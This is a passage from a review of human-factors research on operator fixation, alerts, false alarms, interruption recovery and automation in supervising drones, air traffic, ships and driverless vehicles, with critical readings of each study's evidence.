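Imbert, Hodgetts and colleagues (2014), in *Attentional costs and failures in air traffic control notifications*, tested a milder form of removal along with four other alerts. Thirty air-traffic specialists, mostly engineers, guided an aircraft along a route on a large simulated radar screen. Each type of alert appeared eight times, on an aircraft well away from the one they were guiding, and they had to click on it.

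Two of the designs, static red text and blinking red text, were already in use in French control centres. People missed 20 of the 240 static alerts and 21 of the 240 blinking ones. They missed no alerts with the other three designs. One of these darkened the rest of the radar picture and made the affected aircraft vibrate, another drew circles that closed in on the aircraft, and the third put a pulsating yellow box around its label.

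Darkening the screen led people to make more errors in guiding their own aircraft than either kind of text or the box did. Some said that it forced them to drop a task that might matter more than the alert, and that they found it hard to resume that task. The circles also harmed the main task, but the box did not, and Imbert and colleagues judged it the best compromise.

This is good evidence that a moving signal can catch attention without hiding anything, but the participants may not have been very absorbed. They received 40 alerts in about 20 minutes and were told to deal with each one first. An operator who expects an alert every half minute may notice one more easily than an operator whose drones have flown for an hour without trouble.

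Saint-Lot, Imbert and Dehais (2020), in *Red Alert*, used rarer alerts and harder traffic. Twenty-two experienced controllers each worked through two 15-minute scenarios with six collision alerts in each. The usual blinking text appeared alone in one scenario, while in the other an orange-red tint also covered the whole screen for 0.3 seconds. The tint, which nobody had told the controllers about, was 15 percent opaque, so the aircraft stayed visible.

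Participants detected 69.4 percent of the alerts with the flash and 57.9 percent without it. This gain of 11.5 percentage points is about 0.7 of an alert per scenario, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 23 points. Participants also responded faster with the flash, in an average of 6.4 seconds compared with 9.7, and guided their aircraft about equally well in both scenarios.

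Half of the controllers later said they had understood the flash. They detected 91.7 percent of the alerts when it was on, whereas the other half detected 47 percent and did no better with the flash than without it. Some of the second group thought the screen was faulty or that the researchers were trying to distract them.

Saint-Lot and colleagues conclude that training is necessary, but their results do not show that a minute of it would bring everyone up to 92 percent. They asked about understanding only after the scenarios, and a controller who spotted an alert just after a flash had a chance to work out the connection. Detecting alerts may therefore have led to understanding, as well as the reverse. The controllers who understood also responded faster overall, and the flash did not significantly widen that gap, so they may simply have been more alert. An experiment that explained the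 flash to half of the controllers beforehand would separate these possibilities.

### Dimming and guiding

The flash lasts 0.3 seconds no matter how long the operator has been staring. Srinivasan and Elmqvist (2026), in *The Attention-Aware Pipeline*, propose dimming whatever a person has looked at for too long. They became wary of adding cues after an experiment in which eight pairs of people searched a scene together. Coloured overlays showing where each partner had looked were helpful on a sparse chart but interfered with the search on a detailed terrain map. This is a problem for operators, who need guidance most when the map is crowded.

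One proposal is to drain the colour from the object the operator is staring at over one or two seconds, then restore it as soon as the operator looks away. The researchers had not tested this, and they list whether it breaks tunneling at all as an open question. The operator might look at something useless instead, and if the software dimmed that too, it could gradually remove the whole view. The object may also be the right thing to watch. When the researchers recorded a rehearsing band, the bass player spent 66 percent of the time looking at the bandleader. The bassist needed to look at the leader less, but still needed the leader's cues.

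Shleibik, Sinclair and Haring (2025), in *Saliency-Based Attention Shifting*, propose leading a driver's gaze instead of blocking it. When an automated car met an obstacle it could not identify, it would project symbols onto the windscreen one after another, from where the driver was looking to the obstacle. Their path would pass other things the driver should know about, such as a pedestrian beside the road, and sounds would reinforce the guidance. At publication this was a concept with no prototype or user study. The extra stops are a sensible way to show the driver the wider scene if there is time, but each one makes the driver see the obstacle later.

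### Sound and touch

Jei and colleagues point out that people can detect a sound from any direction, even when they are looking the wrong way, but have to look at a visual display to notice it. They also cite studies in which very conspicuous visual signals annoyed people or made them perform worse. Their own follow-up experiment gave only weak evidence that adding sound helps.

An absorbed operator may not notice even an audible alarm. The crew of Flight 401 did not react to the altitude chime, and Dehais and colleagues report that pilots in flight simulators have failed to respond to both auditory and visual alarms. They attribute this to an inability to disengage. This is plausible, but a pilot who does not respond may instead have heard the alarm and dismissed it.

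If absorption blocks both sight and hearing, adding sound will help less than one might expect. Suppose an operator misses 40 percent of flashing symbols and 30 percent of beeps. If the misses are independent, she will miss both signals 12 percent of the time. If she misses the beep only when she is also too absorbed to see the flash, she will miss both 30 percent of the time, and the beep will alert her to only a quarter of the flashes she misses.

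More alarms can also make matters worse. Dehais and colleagues cite intensive care research suggesting that several alarms at once confuse people. They propose applying removal to sound, silencing minor alarms until the operator has dealt with the important one. In the coastal survey, the software might mute drone 2's reminder about a routine battery check while drone 5 is heading into a storm.

The operator would feel a vibrating wristband wherever she was looking, and it would not mask a radio call. Shleibik and colleagues recommend touch as well as sound for breaking a driver's fixation, but their design uses only sights and sounds. The robot experiment and the two air-traffic display experiments did not use vibration, so they cannot show whether it would break an operator's fixation better than a flash.

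### A colleague with a fresh view

All these signals are meant to direct the operator's attention, so they do much less for an operator who has seen the evidence and explained it away. Machteld van der Vlugt and Peter Wieringa, in a conference volume edited by Johnson (2002), *21st European Annual Conference on Human Decision Making and Control*, argue that alarms are meant to draw attention to a problem in the system, not to overcome a fixation. They cite De Keyser and Woods's observation that fixated operators rejected both advice and weak alarm signals.

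According to Woods and colleagues, a person or team usually needs someone with a fresh point of view to break a fixation. They base this on cases in which people did or did not revise a wrong assessment, but they give no figures. They suggest getting this view by bringing in someone with a different background, having some team members form their views separately, or assigning one person to criticise the others' conclusions.

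Flight 401 shows that extra people can fail to help. The second officer and the maintenance specialist joined in checking the nose wheel, and the approach controller, who had a fresh view, did not mention the altitude. A useful colleague has to stay out of the problem the operator is working on and point out specifically what the operator has missed, for instance that drone 5 has been waiting for two minutes.

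A plain statement may not be enough if the operator is sure that she is right. Van der Vlugt and Wieringa draw on a communication theory by the psychologist Paul Watzlawick and his colleagues, in which a fixated person's behaviour makes sense to them and they do not realise what effect it is having. A helper must therefore understand that point of view before trying to change it. A colleague might ask the operator why she thinks the wind is slowing drone 3, and what she would expect to see if the motor were failing. Van der Vlugt and Wieringa offer this approach as a starting point and report no experiment. They acknowledge that such interventions between people normally take days or even years, while operators have minutes or hours.

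Even a good colleague may notice a fixation too late. Suppose a supervisor checks on each of six operators once every five minutes. If a fixation begins at a random moment, the supervisor will reach that operator two and a half minutes later on average. That could be soon enough to correct a long, mistaken diagnosis of drone 3, but too late for a drone 40 seconds from a storm.

### Catching up on what she missed

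Once the operator has looked up from drone 3, she has to find out what happened in the meantime. St. John, Smallman and Manes (2005), in *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, found that letting operators replay the missed minutes at high speed could be worse than giving them no help.

They asked 35 people to watch about 50 aircraft on a naval display and report significant changes, such as an aircraft coming within a certain distance of the ship. Five times in each 15-minute scenario, the screen went blank for 30 seconds or two minutes while the aircraft kept moving. An average of seven people used each of five displays:

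| Display | What it added | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | Slow responses and many misses |
| Basic replay | Everything since the start of the last interruption, at 20 times normal speed | No fewer misses, and slower than baseline once the analysis separated easy from hard changes |
| Marked replay | The same replay, with red triangles on aircraft that had changed | Fewer misses than baseline, but more than with permanent markers |
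| Permanent markers | Red triangles that stayed until the person reported the change | Few misses, but the most wrong reports |
| Change list | A table with the time, aircraft and type of each change | 57 percent faster than baseline, no misses and the fewest wrong reports |

With the list, people took an average of ten seconds to report a change that had happened during an interruption, compared with 23 seconds with the baseline display and 32 with the basic replay. The triangles showed which aircraft had changed but not how, so people often guessed.

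The people with the basic replay kept using it anyway, more than 30 times per scenario. If each replay covered three minutes, it would last nine seconds, and 31 of them would take up nearly five minutes of a 15-minute scenario. The replay was meant to help people recover lost awareness, but it also gave them something else to watch. St. John and colleagues think people overestimate how well they can spot changes by watching.

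Scott, Mercier and colleagues (2006), in *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, tried to improve replay for people supervising four simulated drones. They added a timeline with a bookmark for each past event. In one version, clicking a bookmark showed the map as it had been at that moment. In the other, the person could also play back any stretch of time. Nine students took part, three with each version and three with neither. They left six times in 35 minutes to do a different task in another room for about two minutes.

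Students with either version of the aid later detected 90 percent of the events they had missed, compared with 75 percent for those without. This difference was only a trend, and the aids did not significantly change how fast people recovered (p = 0.63). Scott and colleagues also report significantly better decisions in simple situations, but their p-value of 0.102 is just above the already lenient limit of 0.1 they had set. The students without the aids already had a message history that showed critical events in red, so the comparison was demanding.

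The students' habits are more informative than the averages. They relied mainly on bookmarks for threats and targets, and several found the timeline cluttered with changes in the drones' status. An operator returning from drone 3 would probably do best with a short list of events that require a decision. A later project, described on the University of Waterloo's *Interruption Recovery Aids for Mission Control Operations* page, found that an interactive timeline of past events helped people supervising a team recover from interruptions faster and more accurately.

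Someone who returns from an interruption in another room knows that she has been away, and St. John and colleagues even sounded a signal ten seconds before the screen returned. An operator who has fixated on drone 3 for four minutes, however, may not realise that she has anything to catch up on. A list can speed her recovery, but something else may have to make her look at it.

### Choosing a remedy with a forecast

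A forecast could help the software choose among these remedies, because they differ in how fast they work and how much they disturb the operator. Suppose that rerouting drone 5 takes ten seconds, and that hiding drone 3's video and showing an explanation takes four. The software must then hide the video at least 14 seconds before drone 5 reaches a storm, and 20 seconds would leave a small margin. A possible sequence is:

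| Forecast | Remedy | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Drone 5 will need a decision in ten minutes | Ask a colleague to speak to the operator | It takes up the colleague's time |
| Drone 5 will reach a storm in 40 seconds | Put a pulsating box around drone 5 | She may not see it |
| 30 seconds remain and she has not looked | Add a spoken warning that names drone 5 | It may mask a radio call |
| 20 seconds remain and she still has not looked | Replace drone 3's video with an explanation | Drone 3 goes unwatched for four seconds |
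| No drone will need her for the next minute | List the events she missed | She may spend too long on the list |

The software would also have to forecast what will happen to drone 3. Suppose the operator has a 60 percent chance of missing the storm if her screen stays as it is and a 10 percent chance if drone 3's video disappears, and that a missed storm destroys drone 5 half the time. Hiding the video then lowers the risk of losing drone 5 from 30 percent to 5 percent. That is well worth four seconds without a picture if drone 3 is cruising over the sea, but if it is about to land beside a crowd, the loss of video could do more harm than the storm.

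None of these experiments tested such a scheme. In the robot experiment, the experimenter chose when the video disappeared, and it disappeared for everyone in the group with the aid. In the Red Alert scenario, the flash accompanied every alert, and Saint-Lot and colleagues leave it to future work to trigger the flash only when a controller seems inattentive. The work on flashing hazards came closest, since it used a forecast to decide when to give a cue, but it had only one kind of cue.

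Srinivasan and Elmqvist discuss software that would predict tunneling and dim the display before the tunneling began. They have not built it, and they expect that operators would have trouble trusting it. If the software succeeds, the tunneling never happens, so the operator sees her display dim for no apparent reason and has no evidence that this helped.

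## What happens when the prediction is wrong?

A detector that is right 90 percent of the time can still be wrong in most of its warnings. Suppose software divides an operator's shift into ten-second windows and classifies her as fixated or not in each one. She is fixated in 5 percent of the windows, and the software is right 90 percent of the time, whether or not she is fixated. Out of 1,000 windows, she is fixated in 50, and the software warns her in 45 of these. It also warns her in 10 percent of the other 950, which adds 95 false alarms. Only 45 of the 140 warnings, or about 32 percent, are correct.

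In general, let p be the proportion of windows in which she is fixated, H the proportion of those in which the software warns her, and F the proportion of the remaining windows in which it warns her by mistake. Then

share of warnings that are correct = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

The result depends heavily on p. If she were fixated half the time, 90 percent of the same detector's warnings would be correct. If she were fixated 5 percent of the time, F would have to fall from 10 to 4.7 percent for half of the warnings to be correct.

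A designer can reduce false alarms without improving the detector by raising the threshold, the score at which the software gives a warning, but this also increases misses. The table shows this trade-off for the same detector over 1,000 windows, assuming that its scores follow normal curves with equal spread.

| Threshold | Fixations caught, out of 50 | Fixations missed | False alarms | Warnings that are correct | False alarms per hour |
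|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 49 | 1 | 290 | 14% | 104 |
| Middle | 45 | 5 | 95 | 32% | 34 |
| High | 35 | 15 | 19 | 65% | 7 |

The best of these thresholds depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The high one does the least harm if a miss is less than about 8 times as bad as a false alarm, and the low one does the least if a miss is more than about 49 times as bad. But this calculation assumes that the hundredth false alarm does no more harm than the first. It also assumes that operators behave the same way whichever threshold the designer picks, and experiments suggest that they don't.

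### How each kind of error changes what operators do

Joachim Meyer distinguishes between compliance and reliance. An operator complies when she turns to a problem because an alarm sounds, and relies on the alarm when she attends to other things because it is silent. False alarms should reduce compliance, and misses should reduce reliance.

Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tested this with an eye tracker in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (2005). Thirty-nine student pilots each flew one simulated drone to a series of targets, searched the camera view for camouflaged objects and watched gauges for ten system failures. One group had no help with the gauges. A second had an audible alert that never erred. The other two groups had alerts that were 60 percent reliable. One of these alerts gave three false alarms and one miss, and the other gave three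 misses and one false alarm. The researchers told the pilots in these two groups which error to expect more often.

| | No alert | Perfect alert | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking time spent on the gauges, low workload | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Camouflaged objects found, low workload | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |
| Failures detected, high workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
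| Time to respond to a failure, high workload | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Time from alert to first look, high workload | 19 s (from the failure) | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |

The pilots whose alert often missed failures kept checking the gauges themselves and found fewer objects on the ground, though that difference was only marginally significant. When their alert sounded, they looked within four seconds. Pilots whose alert gave false alarms waited 16 seconds to look, then seemed to spend about seven more seconds making sure the failure was real.

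The imperfect alerts harmed failure detection only under high workload, when a failure occurred while the pilot was examining an image. Under low workload, every group detected every failure. An operator absorbed in drone 3's motor readings is much like the busy pilots, who did worse with either imperfect alert than with no alert.

The exact figures are less certain than the pattern. The reported statistics imply that the main analyses covered about 30 pilots, or seven or eight per group. For pilots with no alert, the average first look also came later than the average response, so the two averages cannot describe the same set of failures. But *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (Dixon and Wickens, 2006) reports a similar division in two experiments, with 32 and 24 participants. False alarms were associated with poorer detection of system failures, and misses with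 poorer performance on the other tasks.

### Do false alarms also make people check more?

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) found that people don't ignore the gauges until an alarm sounds, even when the alarm gives false alarms but never misses a failure. They could do so if compliance and reliance were independent. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In 80 test trials, half with a failure, one group's alert gave 32 false alarms and no misses, and another's gave 32 misses and no false alarms.

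Students whose alert gave false alarms took 1.9 seconds on average to report a failure, compared with 0.9 for those whose alert missed some failures and 0.8 for those with no alert. They were also worst at telling failures from normal readings. Even before any alarm sounded, they steered less accurately than students with a perfect alert, which suggests they were already looking at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms reduce both compliance and reliance, and so do more harm than misses.

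Another explanation for the extra checking is that students looked early to prepare for the next alarm, a possibility Dixon and colleagues also raise. This alert sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, so students could be almost certain that they would soon have to judge the gauge. It stayed silent throughout only eight trials per person, which is little evidence about how people treat silence.

### A study in which more false alarms helped

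Wickens and Colcombe (2007) took a more favourable view of false alarms in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*. Student pilots steered a cursor with a joystick while watching a traffic display for aircraft that would pass within three miles. In the first experiment, 12 pilots had an alert that made 10 false alarms and 10 misses in 80 encounters. In the second, 12 others had an alert that made 16 false alarms and 4 misses.

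The pilots in the second experiment were much better at telling conflicts from safe encounters. Their sensitivity score, which is zero for guessing and rises with accuracy, was 3.38, compared with 1.89 in the first. They also steered better, with an average error of 245 compared with 274 (p = 0.05). Because their alert seldom missed a conflict, they probably felt less need to watch the traffic. But false alarms slowed them by about a second in some conditions, including when steering was easy.

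The two alerts were tested in separate experiments, so pilots were not randomly assigned to them. The second alert was also slightly better at distinguishing conflicts from non-conflicts, but Wickens and Colcombe doubt that this could account for such a large gain, and they leave part of it unexplained.

The alert prone to false alarms in the drone experiment had a similar ratio, 3 to 1, so the ratio does not seem to explain why the two results differ. A likelier reason is what the pilots were doing when the alert came. Someone steering a cursor can glance at a traffic display six degrees away and look back, but someone examining a drone image has to interrupt a search, and will be slower to do so for an alarm that may be false. If so, false alarms do the most harm to the people a fixation detector is meant to help.

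Copying the 4 to 1 ratio would be a mistake in any case, because more than half of the encounters in the second experiment were conflicts, and about 70 percent of the alerts were correct. If the same alert were used to detect an event that happened only 5 percent of the time, about 9 percent of its warnings would be correct, and it would give roughly 100 false alarms for each miss. The fixation detector described earlier could achieve 4 to 1 only by missing about 10 of the 50 fixations. Wickens and Colcombe also warn against extending their result to very low thresholds.

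### Trusting a system to catch everything

An alert that is nearly always right causes a different problem, because operators who rely on it may not notice the rare failure it misses. In the drone experiment, pilots with the perfect alert spent less than half as much time looking at the gauges as those with no alert. This was efficient because the alert never failed. If it had missed one failure in a hundred, they would have had little reason to look at the gauges more often until that miss occurred.

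Some operators respond more slowly as software does more. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014), pilots responded more slowly on a monitoring task when the whole process was automatic than when the computer found the target and they decided whether to fire.

However, trust does not always grow. Wohleber et al. (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, gave people imperfect automation for a surveillance task with several drones. Over time, they depended on it less in the more demanding task and became less accurate, especially when its reliability was low. An operator can therefore stop using an aid without checking carefully herself.

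### Choosing the next robot for the operator

Instead of only warning operators, Crandall and colleagues calculated which robot an operator should attend to next. They used the same eight-minute maze task, in which people with eight robots had sent too many of them into the maze. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost.

Their simulation sorted robots into five states, such as waiting for a destination, needing a new route or making good progress. A policy ranked the states for each minute of the mission, and the operator would always help a robot in the highest-ranked occupied state. Robots making good progress always came last, and the other four states could be ranked in 24 ways, so over eight minutes there were 24⁸, or about 110 billion, possible policies. The researchers searched these with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the best candidates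 and alters or combines others.

The resulting policy gave low priority to sending robots into the maze during the last three minutes, which would correct the mistake people had made. It also gave high priority to rerouting robots in the first minute, though the researchers could see no clear reason to. The simulation predicted that people who followed the policy would score almost three points more.

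Twelve new participants each tried three versions of the interface with eight robots:

| Version | Who chose the next robot | Choices that matched the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | The participant | About 50% |
| Guided | The participant, with recommended robots highlighted in orange | About 60% |
| Auto | The software, when the participant clicked "Next" | More than 95% |

Random choices would have matched 30 percent of the time. People scored highest with the manual and guided versions, but the differences were not significant (p = 0.61). Following the policy did not produce the promised gain.

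One cause was a computer upgrade that had made the mouse's scroll wheel more sensitive. This cut the time people needed for a visual search from 20 seconds to 15, so the simulation no longer matched the task. After the researchers corrected for this, the simulation still overestimated the number of objects collected and predicted fewer than half of the robot losses that occurred.

The more interesting error was that the model did not account for the auto version changing how people worked. The policy may have been good for the operators in the model, but real operators spent about 1.6 seconds longer on each interaction than with the manual version, because they first had to understand the situation of a robot they had not chosen. For someone who turned to a robot 60 times, that would add up to 96 seconds of an eight-minute mission. When the researchers put the longer times into the simulation,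 its predictions agreed with the results.

Crandall and colleagues used these results to advise guiding operators rather than dictating to them. Participants' opinions partly supported this advice. Eight of the 12 liked the guided version best, and eight liked the auto version least, often because they could not choose a robot themselves. Several said the highlighting drew their attention to a robot they might otherwise have missed. But three-quarters did not think the recommendations were ideal or important, and participants rated their workload lowest with the auto version.

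The scores alone do not establish that guiding works better. The guided version did not clearly beat the manual one either, and 12 people are too few to rule out a useful difference between any two of the three versions. The analysis also appears to have treated each person's three scores as independent, which makes real differences harder to detect. A better argument for guiding is that a person can ignore a bad recommendation, and the scroll wheel shows how easily a model can start giving them. But the delay requests in the four-drone study suggest that people do not always ignore bad advice.

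None of the three versions would have forced a fixated operator to move on. Even in the auto version, the software chose the next robot only after the participant had decided to leave the current one. It could have sent the operator of five drones to drone 5 instead of drone 2, but only after she had finished with drone 3 and clicked "Next".

### Letting software take over

If the operator doesn't respond to drone 5, the software could reroute it round the storm. The advantage is that the software doesn't need to get her attention or detect whether she is fixated. It can wait until the last moment when a new route would still work, then act if nobody else has.

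Suppose the operator misses 10 percent of storms without help, and the automatic rerouting fails 5 percent of the time. If she keeps checking as before and the failures are independent, drones will fly into 0.5 percent of storms. If she trusts the software and never checks, they will fly into 5 percent. That is ten times the rate with checking, but half the rate without automation. Automatic rerouting is therefore worthwhile even with a complacent operator, provided that it fails less often than she would alone and that its failures are no more serious.

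That second condition may not hold. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) summarise their earlier meta-analysis of 18 studies in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. In those studies, more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people had less situation awareness and performed worse when the automation failed. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Few of the studies involved experienced operators doing realistic work.

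Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack model's prediction that operators handle failures worse when more of their work is automated. Expert operators in a full nuclear control-room simulator used automation to help them run test procedures on a pressure-relief system. With more automation, the operators did not manage faults significantly worse, and one measure of their situation awareness improved. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the model had little to offer designers of complex systems.

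Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues reply that the automation never failed. The fault was in the plant, where a valve did not close, and the operators still had working software to help them deal with it. The awareness measure was based on operators' answers about which readings were important, and an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The study also did not measure routine performance and may have had too few crews to reveal a difference. However, the operators' own ratings did suggest that they felt more out of touch when they had more automation.

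The objection about the valve is the most serious, because the lumberjack effect is a claim about what happens when the software itself fails. But the experiment shows that experts can have a lot of automation and still handle a fault in the equipment, which is often what a supervisor needs to do. It doesn't show what would happen if the rerouting software sent drone 5 into the storm.

### Taking over the task that holds her

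Software could also take over drone 3, which is absorbing the operator's attention, so that she can deal with drone 5. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) tested a similar approach in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*. Participants identified targets seen by a drone, helped a ground robot past obstacles, answered radio messages and watched a map for icons that moved. When a participant noticed too few movements, the software began identifying the drone's targets automatically.

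People noticed more changes and rated their workload lower with this adaptive help than with automation that did not depend on their performance. Both were better than no automation. This is encouraging evidence for automating one task when an operator neglects another, because the software responded to actual misses instead of inferring them from gaze.

Misses are a slow and noisy signal. An operator who normally notices 70 percent of changes will miss two in a row 9 percent of the time by chance. If the software took over after two misses, it would often do so when she was working normally. Requiring more misses would reduce these errors but delay the takeover, and a drone could be lost in the meantime.

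It also matters which part of the work the software removes. Wickens and Dixon (2002), in *Workload Demands of Remotely Piloted Vehicle Supervision and Control*, had 18 licensed pilots fly a simulated drone with and without automatic navigation. The automation reduced some of the interference between tasks, but pilots still had to manipulate and interpret the camera images. If an operator is absorbed in diagnosing drone 3's motor and an autopilot takes over its steering, she may spend the time saved on the diagnosis instead of checking drone 5.

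People differ in how much automation suits them. In *The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2013), participants managed a convoy with the help of a route-planning agent and looked for threats around them. More autonomy generally improved performance and reduced workload. But people with high spatial ability did worse at the highest level of autonomy, while those with low spatial ability kept improving. People who rated themselves poor at controlling their attention did not benefit from more autonomy, which is discouraging if they are also the most likely to fixate.

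### Does it help to show uncertainty?

A display that shows the software's confidence in each warning should let an operator respond quickly to strong warnings and postpone weak ones. The fixation detector could give a red warning above its high threshold and an amber one between the middle and high thresholds. About 65 percent of the red warnings would be correct, but only 12 percent of the amber ones. The operator could respond to a red warning immediately, but finish reading a gauge before responding to an amber one.

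Wickens and Colcombe tested a three-level alert of this kind in both of their experiments. It gave no general benefit, and the extra information tended to hurt performance most when pilots were busiest. In the first experiment, pilots responded faster with the alert when steering was easy but slower when steering was hard, and they steered less accurately overall. In the second, they detected conflicts less accurately with it when steering was hard, and the visual version also slowed them.

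The amber level may have been part of the problem. The software used it for aircraft that would pass three or four miles away, just inside or outside the limit. About half of these turned out to be conflicts, so the pilot had to make the hardest judgements herself. A middle level that meant "probably safe" might have saved her work. Wickens and Colcombe cite an earlier result more favourable to graded alerts, a 1988 experiment by Sorkin and colleagues in which they helped people respond to the alerted task when steering was difficult.

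People also make poor use of stated confidence in simpler tasks. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants decided whether a signal was present with help from an accurate aid that gave an answer and an estimate of its certainty. They combined this advice with their own judgement much less efficiently than pairs of people combined their judgements. The thesis *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* reports that graded judgements from an aid helped no more than yes-or-no answers. Presenting the graded judgements as confidence ratings, likelihood ratios or words did not solve the problem.

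These results suggest that designers should not add a percentage to every forecast and expect a busy operator to weigh it correctly. They do not justify hiding uncertainty, because operators in the four-drone study tended to treat near and distant forecasts alike when it was hidden. It may be better for the software to turn the uncertainty into an instruction. If drone 3's battery will last between 12.5 and 18.75 minutes, the display could tell the operator to bring it down within 12. She would lose a few minutes of flying but would not have to interpret a range while drone 5 was waiting.

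## Do the findings hold for people who supervise vehicle fleets and AI agents?

In most of the drone experiments, each operator had a fixed set of vehicles that kept flying whether or not she attended to them. At most companies that run driverless cars, a car requests help when it needs it, software passes the request to someone who is free, and that person then moves on to the next request. AI agents that write code can usually wait for their supervisor, but their mistakes are often hard to see.

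### Driverless cars and trucks

In February 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) sent questions about remote assistance to seven US companies. The companies all described a vehicle that drives itself and a person who gives it advice. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, wrote that a truck should stay safe even if nobody responds to its request, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo wrote that its agents "do not continuously monitor a vehicle or set of vehicles". Its cars resolve most of their own requests before an agent answers, and the rest typically take seconds. Tesla's operators watch a queue of requests and connect to a car only when software assigns it to them. In rare cases they can also drive it at up to 10 miles per hour.

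It is hard to tell from these letters how many vehicles one person handles. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The fleet provides over 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 per agent per hour, so an agent could spend less than two minutes on each ride on average. These averages don't show how many requests arrive at once, and Waymo withheld its operator-to-vehicle ratios as confidential. Markey's report, *Remote Backseat Operators* (2026), criticised the companies' lack of transparency and found that safety practices varied widely. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote control at road works, also treats the number of vehicles one person can manage as an open question, so it includes measurements of how operators perform when several vehicles request help at the same time.

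A shared queue should reduce the harm when an operator stays too long with one vehicle. Suppose ten operators share all the requests and are each busy 60 percent of the time. If one becomes absorbed in a single car, the other nine can take over her share and will each be busy about 67 percent of the time. If she supervised five drones alone and became absorbed in one, the other four would have to wait. Sharpe and Tyndall, in *Designing for human attention*, argue that nobody can sustain perfect attention, so designers should build systems in which imperfect attention is enough. A shared queue and a truck that pulls over by itself both fit that advice.

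Requests should also reduce delays caused by operators not realising that a vehicle needs them, which accounted for most of the waiting in Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment. But a request helps only if the vehicle's software recognises the problem. If the software misreads a road closure and the vehicle drives on, no request appears, and there may be nobody watching. The queue also doesn't help a human agent who has misjudged the scene in front of her and keeps suggesting the same blocked route.

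The companies wrote these descriptions themselves and have an interest in showing that their vehicles depend little on people. In their letters, none of them reports how often an agent overlooked something. Tesla mentions software that detects inattentive or distracted operators, the closest any of the companies comes to describing a lapse detector, but doesn't explain how it works.

### Ships

Ship operators are closer to the drone supervisors in the experiments, because they may have to watch several vessels at once. Høstmark, Strømmen and colleagues (2023) recorded the gaze of experienced navigators who supervised three simulated cargo ships crossing the Oslo fjord (*Proposed method for analysis of eye tracking data from unmanned ship operation*). Two screens showed maps and a third showed video from the ships. Six of the eight participants gave usable recordings.

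Almost nine minutes into the 12-minute scenario, a small boat moved onto a collision course with one of the ships and stayed on it for about two and a half minutes. Five of the six navigators concentrated their gaze around the two vessels. The four whose recordings were still usable also turned from the map to the video. Høstmark and colleagues suggest this might indicate attentional tunneling, though they consider the sample too small for firm conclusions.

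The navigators may simply have been doing their job, since a likely collision deserves close attention. They said afterwards that they had looked at the video to confirm what the map showed. However, the researchers had designed the event so that the boat appeared on the map but not in the ship's camera view. The navigators may therefore have spent some of their time on the video looking for a boat it didn't show.

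A better test of fixation came about a minute after the small boat turned away, when another of the three ships failed to slow down and hit a dock at 10 knots. A navigator still absorbed in the near miss might not have noticed the ship approaching the dock. Høstmark and colleagues do not report who noticed it, or when, although they had asked participants to say aloud what they saw and what they would do.

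### The same hazards around a car and a drone

*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the type of vehicle makes a difference. Eighteen students and research staff monitored one simulated vehicle at a time, a car in some trials and a drone in others. After about ten seconds, a sound signalled a hazard, and up to three other vehicles closed in from about 50 metres away at 15 metres per second. They could come from eight positions around the car, or 14 around the drone, spread over three altitudes.

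Participants had camera views on three large screens, or a vest that vibrated to show where each hazard was coming from, or both. With the vest alone, the screens were off. Everyone did three trials in each of the six combinations. After each trial they reported the number, position and order of the hazards, then filled in the NASA Task Load Index and a questionnaire on situation awareness. The awareness score combines ten ratings, each on a ten-point scale:

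awareness = understanding (3 ratings) + supply (4 ratings) − demand (3 ratings)

Supply is the attention a person has available, and demand is how much the situation requires.

| | Cameras only | Vest only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness, car | 21.3 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| Awareness, drone | 16.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| Workload, car | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Workload, drone | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.8 |

Participants rated their awareness lower (p = 0.017) and their workload higher (p < 0.001) with the drone than with the car. The vest raised awareness scores whether or not the screens were on, and workload did not differ significantly between the three displays (p = 0.46). Wang and colleagues conclude that vibration alone is enough to keep people aware of hazards.

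The ratings don't support such a strong conclusion, because the formula gives a higher awareness score when people rate the situation as less demanding. With the drone, the score was 5.5 points higher for the vest alone than for the cameras alone, and lower ratings of demand account for 3.3 of those points. People facing blank screens may have found the task less demanding because they had less to look at. Their ratings of understanding were not significantly higher with the vest alone (p = 0.092). Wang and colleagues also cite evidence that this questionnaire reflects people's confidence more closely than their knowledge. The participants' reports of where the hazards were could have shown whether awareness was better with the vest alone, but Wang and colleagues do not report how accurate they were.

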